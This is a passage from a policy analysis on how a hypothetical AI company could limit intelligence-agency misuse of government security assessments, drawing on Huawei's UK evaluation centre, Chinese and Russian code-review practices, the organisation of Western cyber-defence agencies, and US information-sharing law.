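By then, the centre had problems largely unrelated to its technical work. American sanctions on Huawei also covered the centre, because it was part of the company, and in November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate subsidiary. The following month, the letter giving the director authority over money and staff expired, and Huawei was late in replacing it. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's choice of products in practice. In July 2020 the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks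 by 2027. The decision followed a review of how new American sanctions would affect the company's products, not the discovery of a backdoor. The NCSC feared that the sanctions would leave it unable to vouch for some of those products.

### The NSA inside Huawei

In March 2014, the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, based on the Snowden documents, that the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden documents reveal NSA infiltrated servers of Chinese telecom giant* says that the operation was code-named Shotgiant and that the agency monitored top executives' communications. One goal was to look for links between Huawei and the Chinese military. According to IEEE Spectrum, the NSA had got in by 2010 and stolen the source code of particular products.

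The NSA also wanted to use Huawei's equipment against the people who bought it. *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) quotes an agency document: "Many of our targets communicate over Huawei-produced products." If the agency knew how to exploit the equipment, it could spy through foreign networks or attack them on the president's orders.

While Britain was inspecting Huawei's products with the company's consent, its closest intelligence partner, the United States, was breaking into the company to learn how to attack the same products. Britain could want a flaw fixed that the United States wanted left open. Huawei equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013, so if the Banbury testers got a flaw fixed for BT, the fix might also protect a network the NSA was spying on.

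The reports don't show that the British centre helped the NSA. The NSA had broken into Huawei by 2010, before the Banbury testers had the code they needed, so it evidently had its own way of getting the code. No published document appears to show the centre passing a flaw to anyone for use in an attack. But Huawei couldn't check, because the only independent audit didn't cover what happened to the findings once they reached GCHQ.

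### China's evaluation centre and the 48-hour rule

Western companies have faced a similar problem in China. In 2003 Microsoft agreed to let the China Information Technology Security Certification Center examine the Windows source code, under a programme it offered to many governments. Western researchers have since identified the centre as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, so Microsoft had in effect shown its code to people who worked for a foreign spy service. No public evidence appears to link that review to a particular attack.

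The evidence is better for China's national vulnerability database, which the same centre runs. In 2017, the security firm Recorded Future compared its publication dates with those of the American equivalent. On average, the Chinese database listed a flaw 13 days after it first became public, and the American one took 33 days. But some of the most dangerous flaws appeared unusually late in the Chinese database. Recorded Future's *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* concludes that the ministry was probably checking whether it could use these flaws before publishing them.

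Recorded Future checked the database again a few months later. *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that the database's operators had changed original publication dates to hide the delays. According to SC Magazine, they had changed the dates of 267 of the 268 suspiciously late entries. They moved one date back by 56 days and another by 236.

A backlog could explain the delays, but it doesn't explain the altered dates well. Even so, the dates don't prove that the ministry used any of these flaws. The flaws were already public elsewhere, so the delays only gave the ministry more time to use them against organisations that relied on the Chinese database for warnings.

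China's 48-hour reporting rule, which took effect in September 2021, gives the state much earlier access to information about flaws. Companies that supply network products in China must report a flaw to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it, whether or not they have a patch. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and from giving the details to foreigners other than the maker. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found that the industry ministry's system shares these reports with other government bodies, and that some reach organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security.

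Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* argues that the rules, together with China's data security law, hacking competitions and private contractors, probably sustain one of the world's largest stocks of usable flaws. Nobody outside the Chinese government can count that stock, or infer from officials' legal access how often they exploit that access.

Under the rule, an honest security assessment could also alert the Chinese government to a flaw before it is fixed. If the Banbury testers had found a serious flaw in late 2021 and reported it to Huawei, as the arrangement required, Huawei would apparently have had two days to tell the Chinese government, while British networks were still running the vulnerable equipment. An AI company that supplies software in China may have the same problem, because an assessor's report of a flaw in that software might start the 48-hour reporting period.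 The company should find out before the test begins which governments it would have to tell.

### Russian source-code reviews and Symantec's refusal

Russia made companies submit source code for review before they could sell some security products there. A Reuters investigation in June 2017 found that Cisco, IBM, SAP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and McAfee had allowed such reviews. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service and the main successor to the KGB, was one of the agencies that required them. Private laboratories usually did the work, and several had past or present ties to the Russian military.

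Companies tried to limit what reviewers could take away by using clean rooms, which are secure rooms where reviewers can read the code but can't copy or change it. In a Reuters investigation carried by Fortune (2017), Alexey Markov, head of the Moscow laboratory Echelon, said that the software companies controlled the rooms his engineers worked in and that nobody could alter or transfer data there. Markov called Echelon independent, though he acknowledged that it did business with Russia's military and law enforcement agencies. Accounts differ about where the reviews took place, according to Channel Futures' *Symantec Takes Stand Against Russian Source Code Review*.

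A clean room protects a company's intellectual property better than it protects the company's customers. Nobody can memorise a large program, but a reviewer can easily remember that one function fails to check the length of its input, and that may be enough to build an attack. HPE let Echelon review the source code of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect intrusions into its networks (Fortune, October 2017). If Echelon's engineers had found a flaw, they could have described it to a Russian agency without copying any code.

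None of Reuters's sources described an attack that came from one of these reviews (IBTimes UK). The controls may have worked, or Russia may have used what it learned in an attack that no one traced back to a review. American officials had warned companies about the danger but told Reuters they had no legal authority to stop the reviews (Firstpost). In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring technology suppliers to tell the Pentagon if they had let foreign governments review their code.

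Symantec, an American maker of security software, refused a review by Echelon because it decided that Echelon "didn't meet our bar" for independence from the Russian government. It gave up the chance to sell its business products in Russia. Symantec had stopped accepting such reviews from any government in early 2016, and McAfee also ended them in 2017. Symantec judged the structural conflict serious enough to refuse without proof that Echelon had misused anything, and it could afford to lose the sales.

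### What an AI company can copy

If Larkfield has to admit an assessor it doesn't fully trust, such as a foreign agency or a laboratory with military clients, it could hold the review in a building that it controls and both sides have inspected. Huawei's headquarters and the British government each approved the Banbury premises. Larkfield could provide the computers, record every session and check what people take out of the building. Like Huawei, it could accept deadlines for handing over documents, so that an auditor could tell whether it was obstructing the review.

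The assessor would need protection too. It should choose its own samples, as the NCSC did in Shanghai, because a company will present its best evidence. The company should also agree in advance not to cut the budget or withdraw access halfway through. Larkfield and the assessor's superiors should receive the findings at the same time. An independent auditor should check whether Larkfield interfered with the testers and whether the agency used their findings for anything except repairs.

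Rules for reviewing source code don't transfer directly to model weights:

| | Source code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What can a reviewer learn by reading it? | How the program works and where it is weak | Almost nothing about the company's security |
| What can a reviewer carry out in memory? | A usable flaw | No useful part of the model |
| What does a thief gain from a full copy? | A program to study, build and maintain | A model that is ready to run |
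| How can the company repair the damage? | It can patch the flaws a thief might find | It can't make the stolen model stop working |
| How can the two sides check they have the right version? | Rebuild the program and compare the result | Compare digital fingerprints of the files |

Larkfield therefore has little reason to show the weights to a security assessor, who needs to see how the company stores them, who can reach them and what would happen if somebody tried to copy them. A ban on copying is also more useful for weights than for source code, since nobody can memorise weights. The digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, would confirm that the storage system under review holds the current model. It wouldn't match if Larkfield had compressed the weights for everyday use, so the company would have to list each version.

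A clean room is suitable for reviewing designs, access rules and the code that protects the weights, but a red team has to attack the network that Larkfield actually uses. During that attack, Larkfield would need to monitor the team's connections and replace the weights with dummy files. It would also have to be ready to fix problems quickly, because neither a clean room nor dummy files can stop testers from remembering how they got in.

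## Separating defensive agencies from signals intelligence

Clean rooms and rules on copying limit what testers can take away. A government can also separate testers from spies by moving its defensive agency out of the signals intelligence organisation. Western countries have tried both combined and separate agencies, and some have switched from one to the other. This gives a rough natural experiment, but the countries differ in size, law and the threats they face, and no government appears to have published how many flaws its defenders reported before and after a switch. There is better evidence on how far companies trusted each agency and what staff lost in the reorganisations.

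### The NSA's two missions

The NSA has both spied on foreign communications and protected American ones since the 1950s. From about 2000 it divided this work between a Signals Intelligence Directorate and an Information Assurance Directorate, which protected classified government networks. Both answered to the NSA director.

In December 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, the President's Review Group, a panel appointed by President Obama, recommended that the NSA focus on foreign intelligence and that most of its other missions move elsewhere. Information Assurance, the NSA's defensive arm, would become a separate agency in the Defense Department and report to the department's cyber policy staff. The group also recommended that different people lead the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. One officer had led both since 2010.

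The group argued that people who have found a way into a system may not want anyone to patch it. Offence also tends to gain influence inside a shared agency, because senior managers notice the intelligence from a successful break-in, while good defence rarely produces anything dramatic. The group had also heard from experts who doubted the NSA's commitment to defence. It accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, and wanted them to keep working together after the split.

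The White House rejected part of this before publishing the report. On 13 December it announced that the NSA and Cyber Command would keep a single head, which it called the most effective way to carry out both missions. Obama's speech on surveillance reform the following month didn't take up the proposal for Information Assurance, which stayed in the NSA.

The NSA moved away from separation in 2016, when its director, Michael Rogers, put the operational staff of its signals intelligence and information assurance directorates into a single Directorate of Operations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016) quotes his complaint that the agency had built "walls of granite" between the two. About 3,000 defensive staff were to move, according to MeriTalk's *The Situation Report*. Federal News Network reported that the head of Information Assurance would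 get a new title and oversee defensive work across six new directorates, so he would no longer have his own directorate.

Supporters thought the old division made little technical sense. Congressman Adam Schiff, quoted by Fortune (2016), called the line between America's collection capabilities and its vulnerabilities "virtually nonexistent". The Cipher Brief noted that an earlier NSA centre had successfully combined the missions, but also reported concerns that technology companies would be less willing to work with the defenders. Emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) objected that the NSA was deciding the country's approach to cybersecurity mostly in secret.

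In October 2019 the NSA again gave its defenders their own directorate. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), the new Cybersecurity Directorate, under Anne Neuberger, would both protect American systems and collect intelligence about foreign cyber threats. This gave companies a visible person to deal with, but it didn't separate defence from intelligence collection. In January 2020 the NSA reported a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and publicly took credit. The agency could have used the flaw for spying, so its decision to report it counts in its favour. But outsiders can't tell whether the reorganisations changed how often the NSA reports flaws, because its 91% figure predates the merger and the government's annual counts begin in 2023.

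Congress has made it hard to stop having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. A 2016 law bars the Pentagon from separating the two jobs until its leaders certify that the change won't harm Cyber Command's work, and no such certification appears to be public. Supporters of the arrangement say that a single commander can decide quickly whether to watch a foreign network or disrupt it. But it also means that the person ultimately responsible for an NSA assessment of an AI company commands both spies and military hackers.

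The United States also has a separate civilian agency, CISA, which Congress created within the Department of Homeland Security in November 2018. It runs its own red teams and has no mission to break into foreign networks. But it depends heavily on the intelligence agencies for knowledge of foreign hackers, and it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. A company might trust CISA more than the NSA but doubt that CISA could imitate a government's top-priority hacking operation.

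### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain opened the NCSC in October 2016 as part of GCHQ. The Danish defence ministry's review, *Analyse af forankringen af CFCS' virksomhedsrettede indsats* (2023), explains the choice. GCHQ had previously shared information with other departments slowly and reluctantly, because it wasn't sure how they would use it. Britain also wanted its scarce experts in one place, with access to secret material and to foreign partner agencies.

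The NCSC tries to offset the secrecy that comes with this arrangement. It has its own building, which visitors can enter without a security clearance, and companies can send staff to work there under the Industry 100 scheme. Forsvarsministeriet concluded that this change of culture had built strong mutual trust and preserved access to intelligence. This is encouraging, but it comes from a ministry whose own cyber centre was also part of an intelligence service.

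British companies have to rely on institutional culture because the law gives them little protection. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 allows an intelligence service to use information it obtained for one of its functions in any of the others. GCHQ can therefore lawfully spy using information the NCSC learned while protecting a company, unless a promise or an internal policy prevents it.

Canada set up its Centre for Cyber Security in October 2018 inside its signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), to give companies and the public one source of expert advice instead of several. Canadian law is stricter than Britain's about entering a private network. The owner must ask in writing, the defence minister must authorise the work, and an independent commissioner must approve the authorisation. CSE may keep information about Canadians obtained through this work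 only if it is essential for preventing harm to the systems being protected. But NSIRA, the watchdog for Canada's intelligence agencies, found that CSE hadn't sufficiently examined whether sharing information between its intelligence and defensive sides complied with privacy law.

Australia's Cyber Security Centre began in 2014 as a joint project of several agencies and became part of the Australian Signals Directorate in July 2018. Companies hesitated to tell it about break-ins, partly because they feared regulators would use the information against them. In 2024 Parliament limited how the government may use information that companies volunteer about an incident. The limits mainly protect companies from enforcement action. They still let the government share the information to help intelligence agencies do their work, so they do little for a company worried about espionage.

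### Germany and France

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, began work in 1991. It grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, which co-owned Crypto AG at the time. The BSI has been under the interior ministry since then, outside the intelligence services.

But the interior ministry also supervises the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, which have reasons to break into phones and computers. German law allows the BSI to help the police and intelligence services investigate threats that involve information technology. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published internal documents showing that the BSI had helped the federal police with software for secretly searching suspects' computers, although it had publicly distanced itself from the project. Critics have since argued that the ministry could tell the BSI to keep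 quiet about a flaw the police wanted to use.

The government that took office in 2021 promised to make the BSI more independent and require all state bodies to report flaws to it, but collapsed in 2024 without doing either. In October 2022, the interior minister had removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme accused him of being too close to an association with Russian links. The ministry later found no grounds for disciplinary proceedings. The affair showed how easily a minister can remove the head of a separate agency, although it had nothing to do with hiding flaws.

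France put its cyber defence agency, ANSSI, under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat in 2009. ANSSI doesn't collect intelligence, and it doesn't share a ministry with the police. A 2018 government review of cyber defence supported this separation on the grounds that companies and citizens accept help more readily from an agency that doesn't spy. The same review strengthened coordination between ANSSI, the military and the intelligence services, so they still share information. The prime minister also authorises the intelligence services' use of surveillance techniques in France, so ANSSI and those services have a common superior, though at a much higher level than in Britain.

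### Denmark moves out and Sweden moves in

Denmark opened its Centre for Cyber Security in December 2012 inside FE, its foreign and military intelligence service. The government wanted the centre to have FE's intelligence and skills, and didn't want to build the same capabilities twice. FE could share anything relevant to cyber defence with the centre. Data the centre collected from companies' networks could go to the rest of FE only in exceptional cases, after special approval.

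Institut for Menneskerettigheder (2019), Denmark's national human rights institute, objected that this one-way wall's only legal basis was a guidance document from the defence ministry (Forsvarsministeriet). The centre said that nobody had broken the rules on sharing. Even so, business groups told the ministry that their members hesitated to join the centre's sensor network, which monitored traffic for signs of attack, because they couldn't see how the centre used their data. Telecoms companies had another reason for caution, since the centre regulated them and could penalise them.

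Most of the business groups nevertheless wanted advice based on intelligence. FE insisted that it couldn't share its most secret knowledge with a centre outside the service, partly because foreign partners trusted FE not to pass their information to other authorities. The ministry considered whether the centre's work with companies should stay where it was or move elsewhere in the defence ministry, but didn't recommend either option.

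The government went further in August 2024, when it created a civilian ministry for societal security. In January 2025 an agency under that ministry took over much of the centre's work, including advice and standard-setting. But FE kept the network security service and operational cyber defence, as the minister told parliament in Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål nr. 3 fra Folketingets Forsvars-, Samfundssikkerheds- og Beredskabsudvalg* (2025). The people who monitor companies' traffic therefore stayed in the intelligence service. Much of the companies' distrust concerned that traffic, so the reform left a large part of the original problem in place.

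Behrndtz and Back (2025), in *Samfundssikkerhed under opbrud*, interviewed the centre's staff before, during and after the change. At a morning meeting in December 2024, managers told the people who were moving to hand in the keys that gave them free access to FE. One employee said it was impossible to do the job properly without intelligence. Another expected future reports to be copied from a private security company. But one employee's account supports the case for moving: a company had refused to let the centre look at its traffic because the centre belonged to an intelligence service. The staff were losing status and access, so their views are better evidence of what they feared than of how well the new agency works.

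There are few results so far. According to Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed's *Årsrapport* (2026), the civilian agency grew from about 160 to 210 employees during 2025, but it couldn't hire fast enough to spend its whole salary budget, and FE was still paying some of the agency's computing costs. In November 2025 the Danish technology trade association IT-Branchen (2025) was still asking the government for clear plans to share more with business.

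Denmark is now building a civilian monitoring network and a cyber operations centre. Ministeriet for Samfundssikkerhed og Beredskab's *Nyt fælles 24/7-situationscenter og særlig indsats på cyberområdet i lyset af hybridkrig* puts the cost at about a billion kroner over four years, which also covers a general crisis centre. The ministry expects the network to be fully working from 2029. The network could offer companies an alternative to FE's sensors, but it also looks much like the duplication that Denmark tried to avoid in 2012.

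In December 2020 the Swedish government told the armed forces, the security police, the civil contingencies agency MSB and the signals intelligence agency FRA to set up a national cybersecurity centre as a joint civilian and military project. Ministers later blamed this arrangement for weak management and unclear responsibility, according to Nordic Defence Sector. A government inquiry had likewise found that the centre lacked "clear goals, missions, and division of responsibilities", as quoted by The Record.

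FRA took over the centre on 1 November 2024. FRA had welcomed the plan when the defence ministry consulted on it, citing its long experience in cybersecurity and saying that its management structure would make the centre simpler to run. In July 2026 FRA also received the cyber staff of the Civil Defence Agency, MSB's successor. MSB had argued that if any of its cyber work moved, all of it should, and had warned that the two agencies would need to share a lot of information afterwards.

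The Swedish case is weaker evidence for putting defenders inside a signals agency than it first appears. The old centre had too many owners, which a single civilian agency might also have fixed. The result will also be hard to judge independently, because the government has asked FRA to develop the model for measuring Sweden's cybersecurity (Nordic Defence Sector).

### Who controls what a company reveals

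The table describes the usual position and leaves out exceptions for emergencies and criminal cases.

| | Who appoints the head? | Who pays? | Whose staff see the findings? | Who can pass them to intelligence officers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA Cybersecurity Directorate | NSA director | Defense Department | The NSA's | The NSA, within American law |
| CISA | The president, with the Senate's consent | Homeland Security | CISA's | CISA, within federal law on sharing |
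| Britain's NCSC | GCHQ | The intelligence agencies' joint budget | GCHQ's | GCHQ |
| Canada's Cyber Centre | CSE | CSE | CSE's | CSE, with limits on Canadians' data |
| Australia's Cyber Security Centre | Signals Directorate | Signals Directorate | The directorate's | The directorate |
| Germany's BSI | The federal government | Interior ministry | The BSI's | The BSI, when the law lets it assist |
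| France's ANSSI | The prime minister | The prime minister's office | ANSSI's | ANSSI, under the prime minister's office |
| Denmark's civilian agency | Its ministry | Its ministry | The civilian agency's | The agency, within rules that a new law may change |
| Sweden's centre | The government | FRA, with government funds | FRA's | FRA |

The last two columns matter more to a company than the first. Nordic Defence Sector reports that Sweden's government chooses the centre's director. This gives the director some independence from FRA's leadership, but the centre's staff still work for FRA. If they learn something useful about a company's foreign customers, they would not need another agency's approval to tell a colleague in intelligence.

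### Does separation remove the conflict?

If a purely civilian agency tests Larkfield, its managers gain nothing from leaving a flaw open, and it has no analysts who want the customers' conversations or codebreakers who would benefit from a recovery key. Separation therefore removes much of the motive for three of the four conflicts described at the start. It does less to address the fourth, because the agency still belongs to a government that buys AI models, and a minister who wants Larkfield's newest model can press for a lenient grade.

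Separation also makes a tester's loyalty easier to judge. An NSA employee who finds a valuable flaw at Larkfield has legitimate duties both to protect the company and to help the agency spy, and may be following orders by putting spying first. A tester from a civilian agency who did the same would be breaking that agency's rules. Companies should be more willing to show their weaknesses to testers whose duties are clear. Denmark's experience suggests that many companies hold back when the testers' employer also spies.

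However, a civilian agency may not have people who can attack as well as a hostile state, so it could borrow some from the NSA. If five NSA hackers join its team for three months, they will return knowing how Larkfield's network is laid out and which engineers have money troubles. The civilian agency can keep their notes and bar them from working on Larkfield's customers for a year or two, but they will still remember what they learned. If they bring NSA tools, the NSA will probably also want a say in what the report reveals about those tools. If too many of the testers are borrowed, the civilian agency would in effect be managing an NSA operation.

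Defensive agencies can also pass findings to signals intelligence as part of their official duties, as when CISA submits a zero-day to the equities process, which the NSA administers. The BSI may have to decide how far to help a police force that reports to the same minister. Separation still helps in such cases because the information has to pass between two institutions, and someone can require a written request, keep a record, or refuse. Within a single agency, colleagues may share the same information informally.

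The best argument against separation is that testers need secret intelligence. A red team that imitates Chinese hackers needs to know how they worked last month, and the agencies that know this guard their sources closely. FE's claim that no outside body could get the same access was self-interested, but the Danish staff who moved feared the same thing. However, an intelligence agency can describe an attack method to civilian testers without learning what they find when they use it. The testers would get less detail, and probably get it later, which matters more for a demanding red-team exercise than for general advice.

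A shortage of staff is a serious objection to separating the agencies in a country the size of Denmark, where two agencies may compete for the same few specialists. It is less persuasive in the United States, which already pays for red teams at both CISA and the NSA. The problem there is mostly the result of government choices, since the government let CISA shrink while giving the NSA more work with AI companies. Similarly, CISA's director is not among the four officials in charge of the June 2026 security partnerships.

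If the NSA does the testing anyway, an internal wall between the testers and the signals intelligence staff is still worth having. Larkfield's findings could be kept on computers that the signals intelligence staff can't open, and the testers could report to a manager with no collection targets. Someone outside the agency could have to approve each exception in writing. Such a wall stops casual sharing, and an inspector can find any deliberate breach in the records. It also keeps most of the benefits of a shared agency, because the defenders can still receive threat intelligence, as they did in Denmark.

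However, a wall can't change what the agency's director wants, and the director may be able to remove it. Rogers merged the NSA's two missions through an internal reorganisation less than three years after a presidential panel had recommended separating them. Denmark's wall rested on ministry guidance that the ministry could rewrite. Larkfield would be safer if the wall were written into law, or at least into its contract, and the agency had to tell the company before any change took effect. The company could then end the test before it had handed everything over.

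## American law on security information that companies share

Congress wrote most American laws on companies' confidential information to stop officials from leaking it to competitors or the public. Larkfield would worry instead that the NSA would keep what it learns to itself and use it for spying. Two laws limit how the government may use security information as well as who may see it. But both apply to information that a company submits, so they give little protection for what government testers find themselves.

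### What the sharing act permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "sharing act") encourages companies to tell the government and one another about attacks and weaknesses. It mainly covers "cyber threat indicators", which the U.S. Code (2024) defines as information needed to describe or identify things such as an attack method, the harm from an incident or a security vulnerability. A vulnerability can be any feature of hardware, software or procedure that could help someone defeat a protection. Larkfield's misconfigured access role would therefore count as one, although the equities process excludes such mistakes.

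Under the U.S. Code, federal agencies may keep and use the indicators they receive only for:

- protecting an information system or the data on it;
- identifying a threat, its source or a vulnerability;
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm;
- protecting a child from a serious threat;
- preventing or prosecuting crimes that arise from those threats of harm, as well as fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

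The act does not list gathering foreign intelligence among the uses it permits. If Larkfield reported a firewall flaw under the act and the NSA used that flaw to read a foreign ministry's email, the agency would appear to be breaking the law.

The NSA's lawyers could counter that attacking a foreign hacker's server protects American systems. They could also point to a later section of the U.S. Code, under which nothing in the act affects "the conduct of authorized law enforcement or intelligence activities". But that section also gives agencies no authority to use shared information for purposes the act doesn't permit. The more natural reading is that intelligence agencies can carry on with their other work but can't use what companies share to do it. Otherwise the list of permitted uses would mean little for the agencies most tempted to ignore it. No court appears to have settled the question,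 and a company might never learn how the NSA's lawyers had answered it.

The sharing act also bars federal and state regulators from using shared indicators against a company's lawful activities, though the indicators can inform new cybersecurity rules. This partly addresses the fear Mitch and colleagues identified that regulators would act on any weakness a government team found. The act does not let an agency make a contract conditional on a company sharing indicators, which matters when the agency is also a customer.

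Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing an indicator in the way the act requires. To get this protection when sharing electronically with the federal government, a company normally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (U.S. Code). The protection covers lawsuits against Larkfield by its customers and investors, but it does not address misuse of the information by the NSA.

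Congress barred the president from making the Defense Department or the NSA a second official entry point for the indicators. But Homeland Security must automatically pass them on to several other departments, including the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. Companies therefore deal with a civilian agency at first, but the intelligence agencies can still see what they send.

The act's enforcement provisions are weak. Agencies must be able to audit their handling of indicators and have "appropriate sanctions" for staff who knowingly break the rules, but the act sets no fine or prison term. Every two years, inspectors general report to Congress on whether agencies used the information properly, and they must publish the unclassified parts of their reports. The act gives a company no right to sue an agency that misuses its information.

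### Two lapses and another deadline

The sharing act was in force in early December 2026, but only through 11 December. Congress first enacted it for ten years and has since renewed it for a few months at a time.

CISA 2015 first expired at the end of September 2025, as the government shut down. A law of 12 November restored it until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). It lapsed again for a few days until Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive. The latest extension came in a stopgap funding law in September. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has also passed a defence bill that would keep the act in force through 2035, but the Senate's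 version has stalled.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). Another short extension may be more likely. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House had sent Congress its requests for a stopgap funding bill running to 31 March, which could also extend the sharing act, as earlier funding laws did.

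Information that a company shares before the act expires stays protected afterwards. Information shared during a gap is not protected unless Congress again renews the act retroactively. The lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little practical effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. But a company planning a test that lasts several months can't be sure the act will stay in force throughout, so it should copy the act's limits on the use of shared information into its contract.

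The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle, also depends on the act. Business groups told House leaders that the administration had made this clear, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). If companies report flaws to the clearinghouse under the act, the list of permitted uses should also bind the NSA, even though the order creating the clearinghouse doesn't mention such a limit.

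### Protection against leaks

The other laws and rules cover more kinds of information, but most do less to control what an agency does with it internally.

| | What it covers | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing act of 2015 | Threat indicators and defensive measures that companies share | Uses outside the list, most regulatory use, public release | Agencies and inspectors general | Staff sanctions that the act leaves open |
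| Protected critical infrastructure information | Security information about vital systems, volunteered to Homeland Security | Public release, use in civil lawsuits, unrelated uses | Prosecutors and the agency | For unlawful disclosure, a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job |
| Trade Secrets Act | Confidential business information that officials learn at work | Disclosure without legal authority | Prosecutors, though a company can challenge a planned release in court | A fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job |
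| Freedom-of-information exemptions | Classified, commercially confidential or otherwise protected records | Usually nothing, since they mostly let an agency refuse a request | A requester can sue for release, and a company can sue to prevent it | None for misuse inside the government |
| Pentagon programme for defence contractors | Incident reports and other security data from contractors | Unauthorised use or release | Mainly the Pentagon | Depends on the agreement and on other laws |

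The definition of protected critical infrastructure information expressly includes past or planned assessments of a system's vulnerability, and "security testing". But the system has to be so vital that its loss would seriously damage the country's security, economy or public health. A data centre that serves hospitals and banks might qualify more easily than a research cluster holding an unreleased model.

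Larkfield would also have to submit the report to Homeland Security with an express request for protection. Giving the same report directly to the NSA wouldn't be enough, and the law doesn't restrict information that the government lawfully obtains in another way. The government may still use a protected report for analysis and any "other informational purpose" related to protecting infrastructure. Exceptions also let it use the report in criminal investigations and disclose it to Congress. A company can't sue to enforce these protections.

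The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority. An NSA analyst who studies Larkfield's network diagram to spy on its customers may not have revealed anything. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the act, though they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information. A separate federal law against stealing trade secrets exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by the government.

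A written promise of confidentiality can give a company a better claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it guarantees confidentiality and then uses or discloses the secret. Larkfield would still have to discover and prove the use.

The freedom-of-information exemptions would probably keep Larkfield's network diagram from a journalist or a competitor, but they do not prevent one NSA employee from showing it to another, which is the greater danger. An agency can withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and supplies in confidence, and it must withhold indicators shared under the 2015 act.

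The Pentagon's rules for defence contractors may matter more in future, because the White House memorandum offers AI companies the kind of technical support those contractors get. The rules commit the Pentagon to protecting information that identifies a contractor or belongs to it. But they also let the Pentagon pass that information to counterintelligence investigators, or to others "for national security purposes". A missile manufacturer that holds the Pentagon's own data might reasonably accept this, but for an AI company with customers around the world, those purposes could include much of the spying the company wanted to rule out. The Pentagon's contract terms let a company sue a private support contractor that misuses its incident report, which is a clearer remedy than it has against the government.

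### What the promises of 2026 are worth

Section 3(b)(ii) of Executive Order 14409 provides for terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure in model tests, but not in security assessments. The text in the Federal Register requires only that the terms be "appropriate" and leaves officials to write them. It doesn't specify who may receive the information, when the government must delete it, or what happens if someone breaks the terms.

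Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its employees. NSPM-11 contains the same clause. If the NSA used an unreleased model in a spying operation during the 30 days, the developer couldn't win a lawsuit by citing the order alone. The president could discipline those responsible, but he could also change the order.

These clauses don't prevent an agency from signing a separate agreement that does create rights, so the developer's legal position depends mostly on what it signs.

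### One report with three kinds of information

Suppose the NSA's assessment report on Larkfield contains the virtualisation zero-day, a network diagram and a list of employees who can access the weights. No single statute clearly stops the agency from using all three for intelligence.

The legal limits on the NSA's use of the zero-day depend on who found it. If Larkfield's engineers found it and reported it under the sharing act, the NSA could use it only for the listed purposes. But if the NSA team found it, Larkfield hasn't shared anything, and the act doesn't appear to apply. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't restrict the NSA either, because using a flaw in another company's software doesn't reveal Larkfield's secrets. The only remaining limit would be the equities process. Larkfield could report the flaw to Homeland Security as soon as it received the NSA team's report, but this wouldn't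 restrict the NSA's use of what it had already learned on its own.

Larkfield supplied the network diagram, so it has a stronger claim to confidentiality. Officials can't lawfully give the diagram to a competitor. However, the sharing act covers only the parts needed to describe a vulnerability or threat, and a complete map of the network goes well beyond that. If Homeland Security accepted the diagram as protected infrastructure information, that would limit the use of the copy it received. No statute clearly stops NSA analysts from using the testers' copy to work out where Larkfield stores a foreign customer's conversations. Collecting those conversations would raise separate questions under surveillance rules.

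The staff list is even harder to protect. A trick for getting an engineer to open a malicious file is a threat indicator, but describing it usually doesn't require the engineers' names. Privacy guidelines require agencies to destroy personal information in indicators shared under the act if they know it is unrelated to a permitted use, but the guidelines wouldn't clearly cover a list that the testers compiled themselves.

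The Privacy Act of 1974 may help some of the employees. It covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not protect an engineer on a temporary visa. It also mainly protects records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or identifying number. Even then, the agency's own staff may see a record if they need it for their work. The act would not necessarily keep the list from an NSA officer who wanted to know which engineers had access to the weights.

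### What a contract can add

The sharing act leaves contracts intact, so Larkfield can ask for stricter terms than the law provides. The useful ones include:

- **Purpose limits.** The NSA may use the findings only to help Larkfield repair its defences. The contract should name the forbidden uses, including intelligence collection, recruiting staff and negotiating over the company's products.
- **Named recipients.** Only listed people may see the findings, and Larkfield must approve additions in writing.
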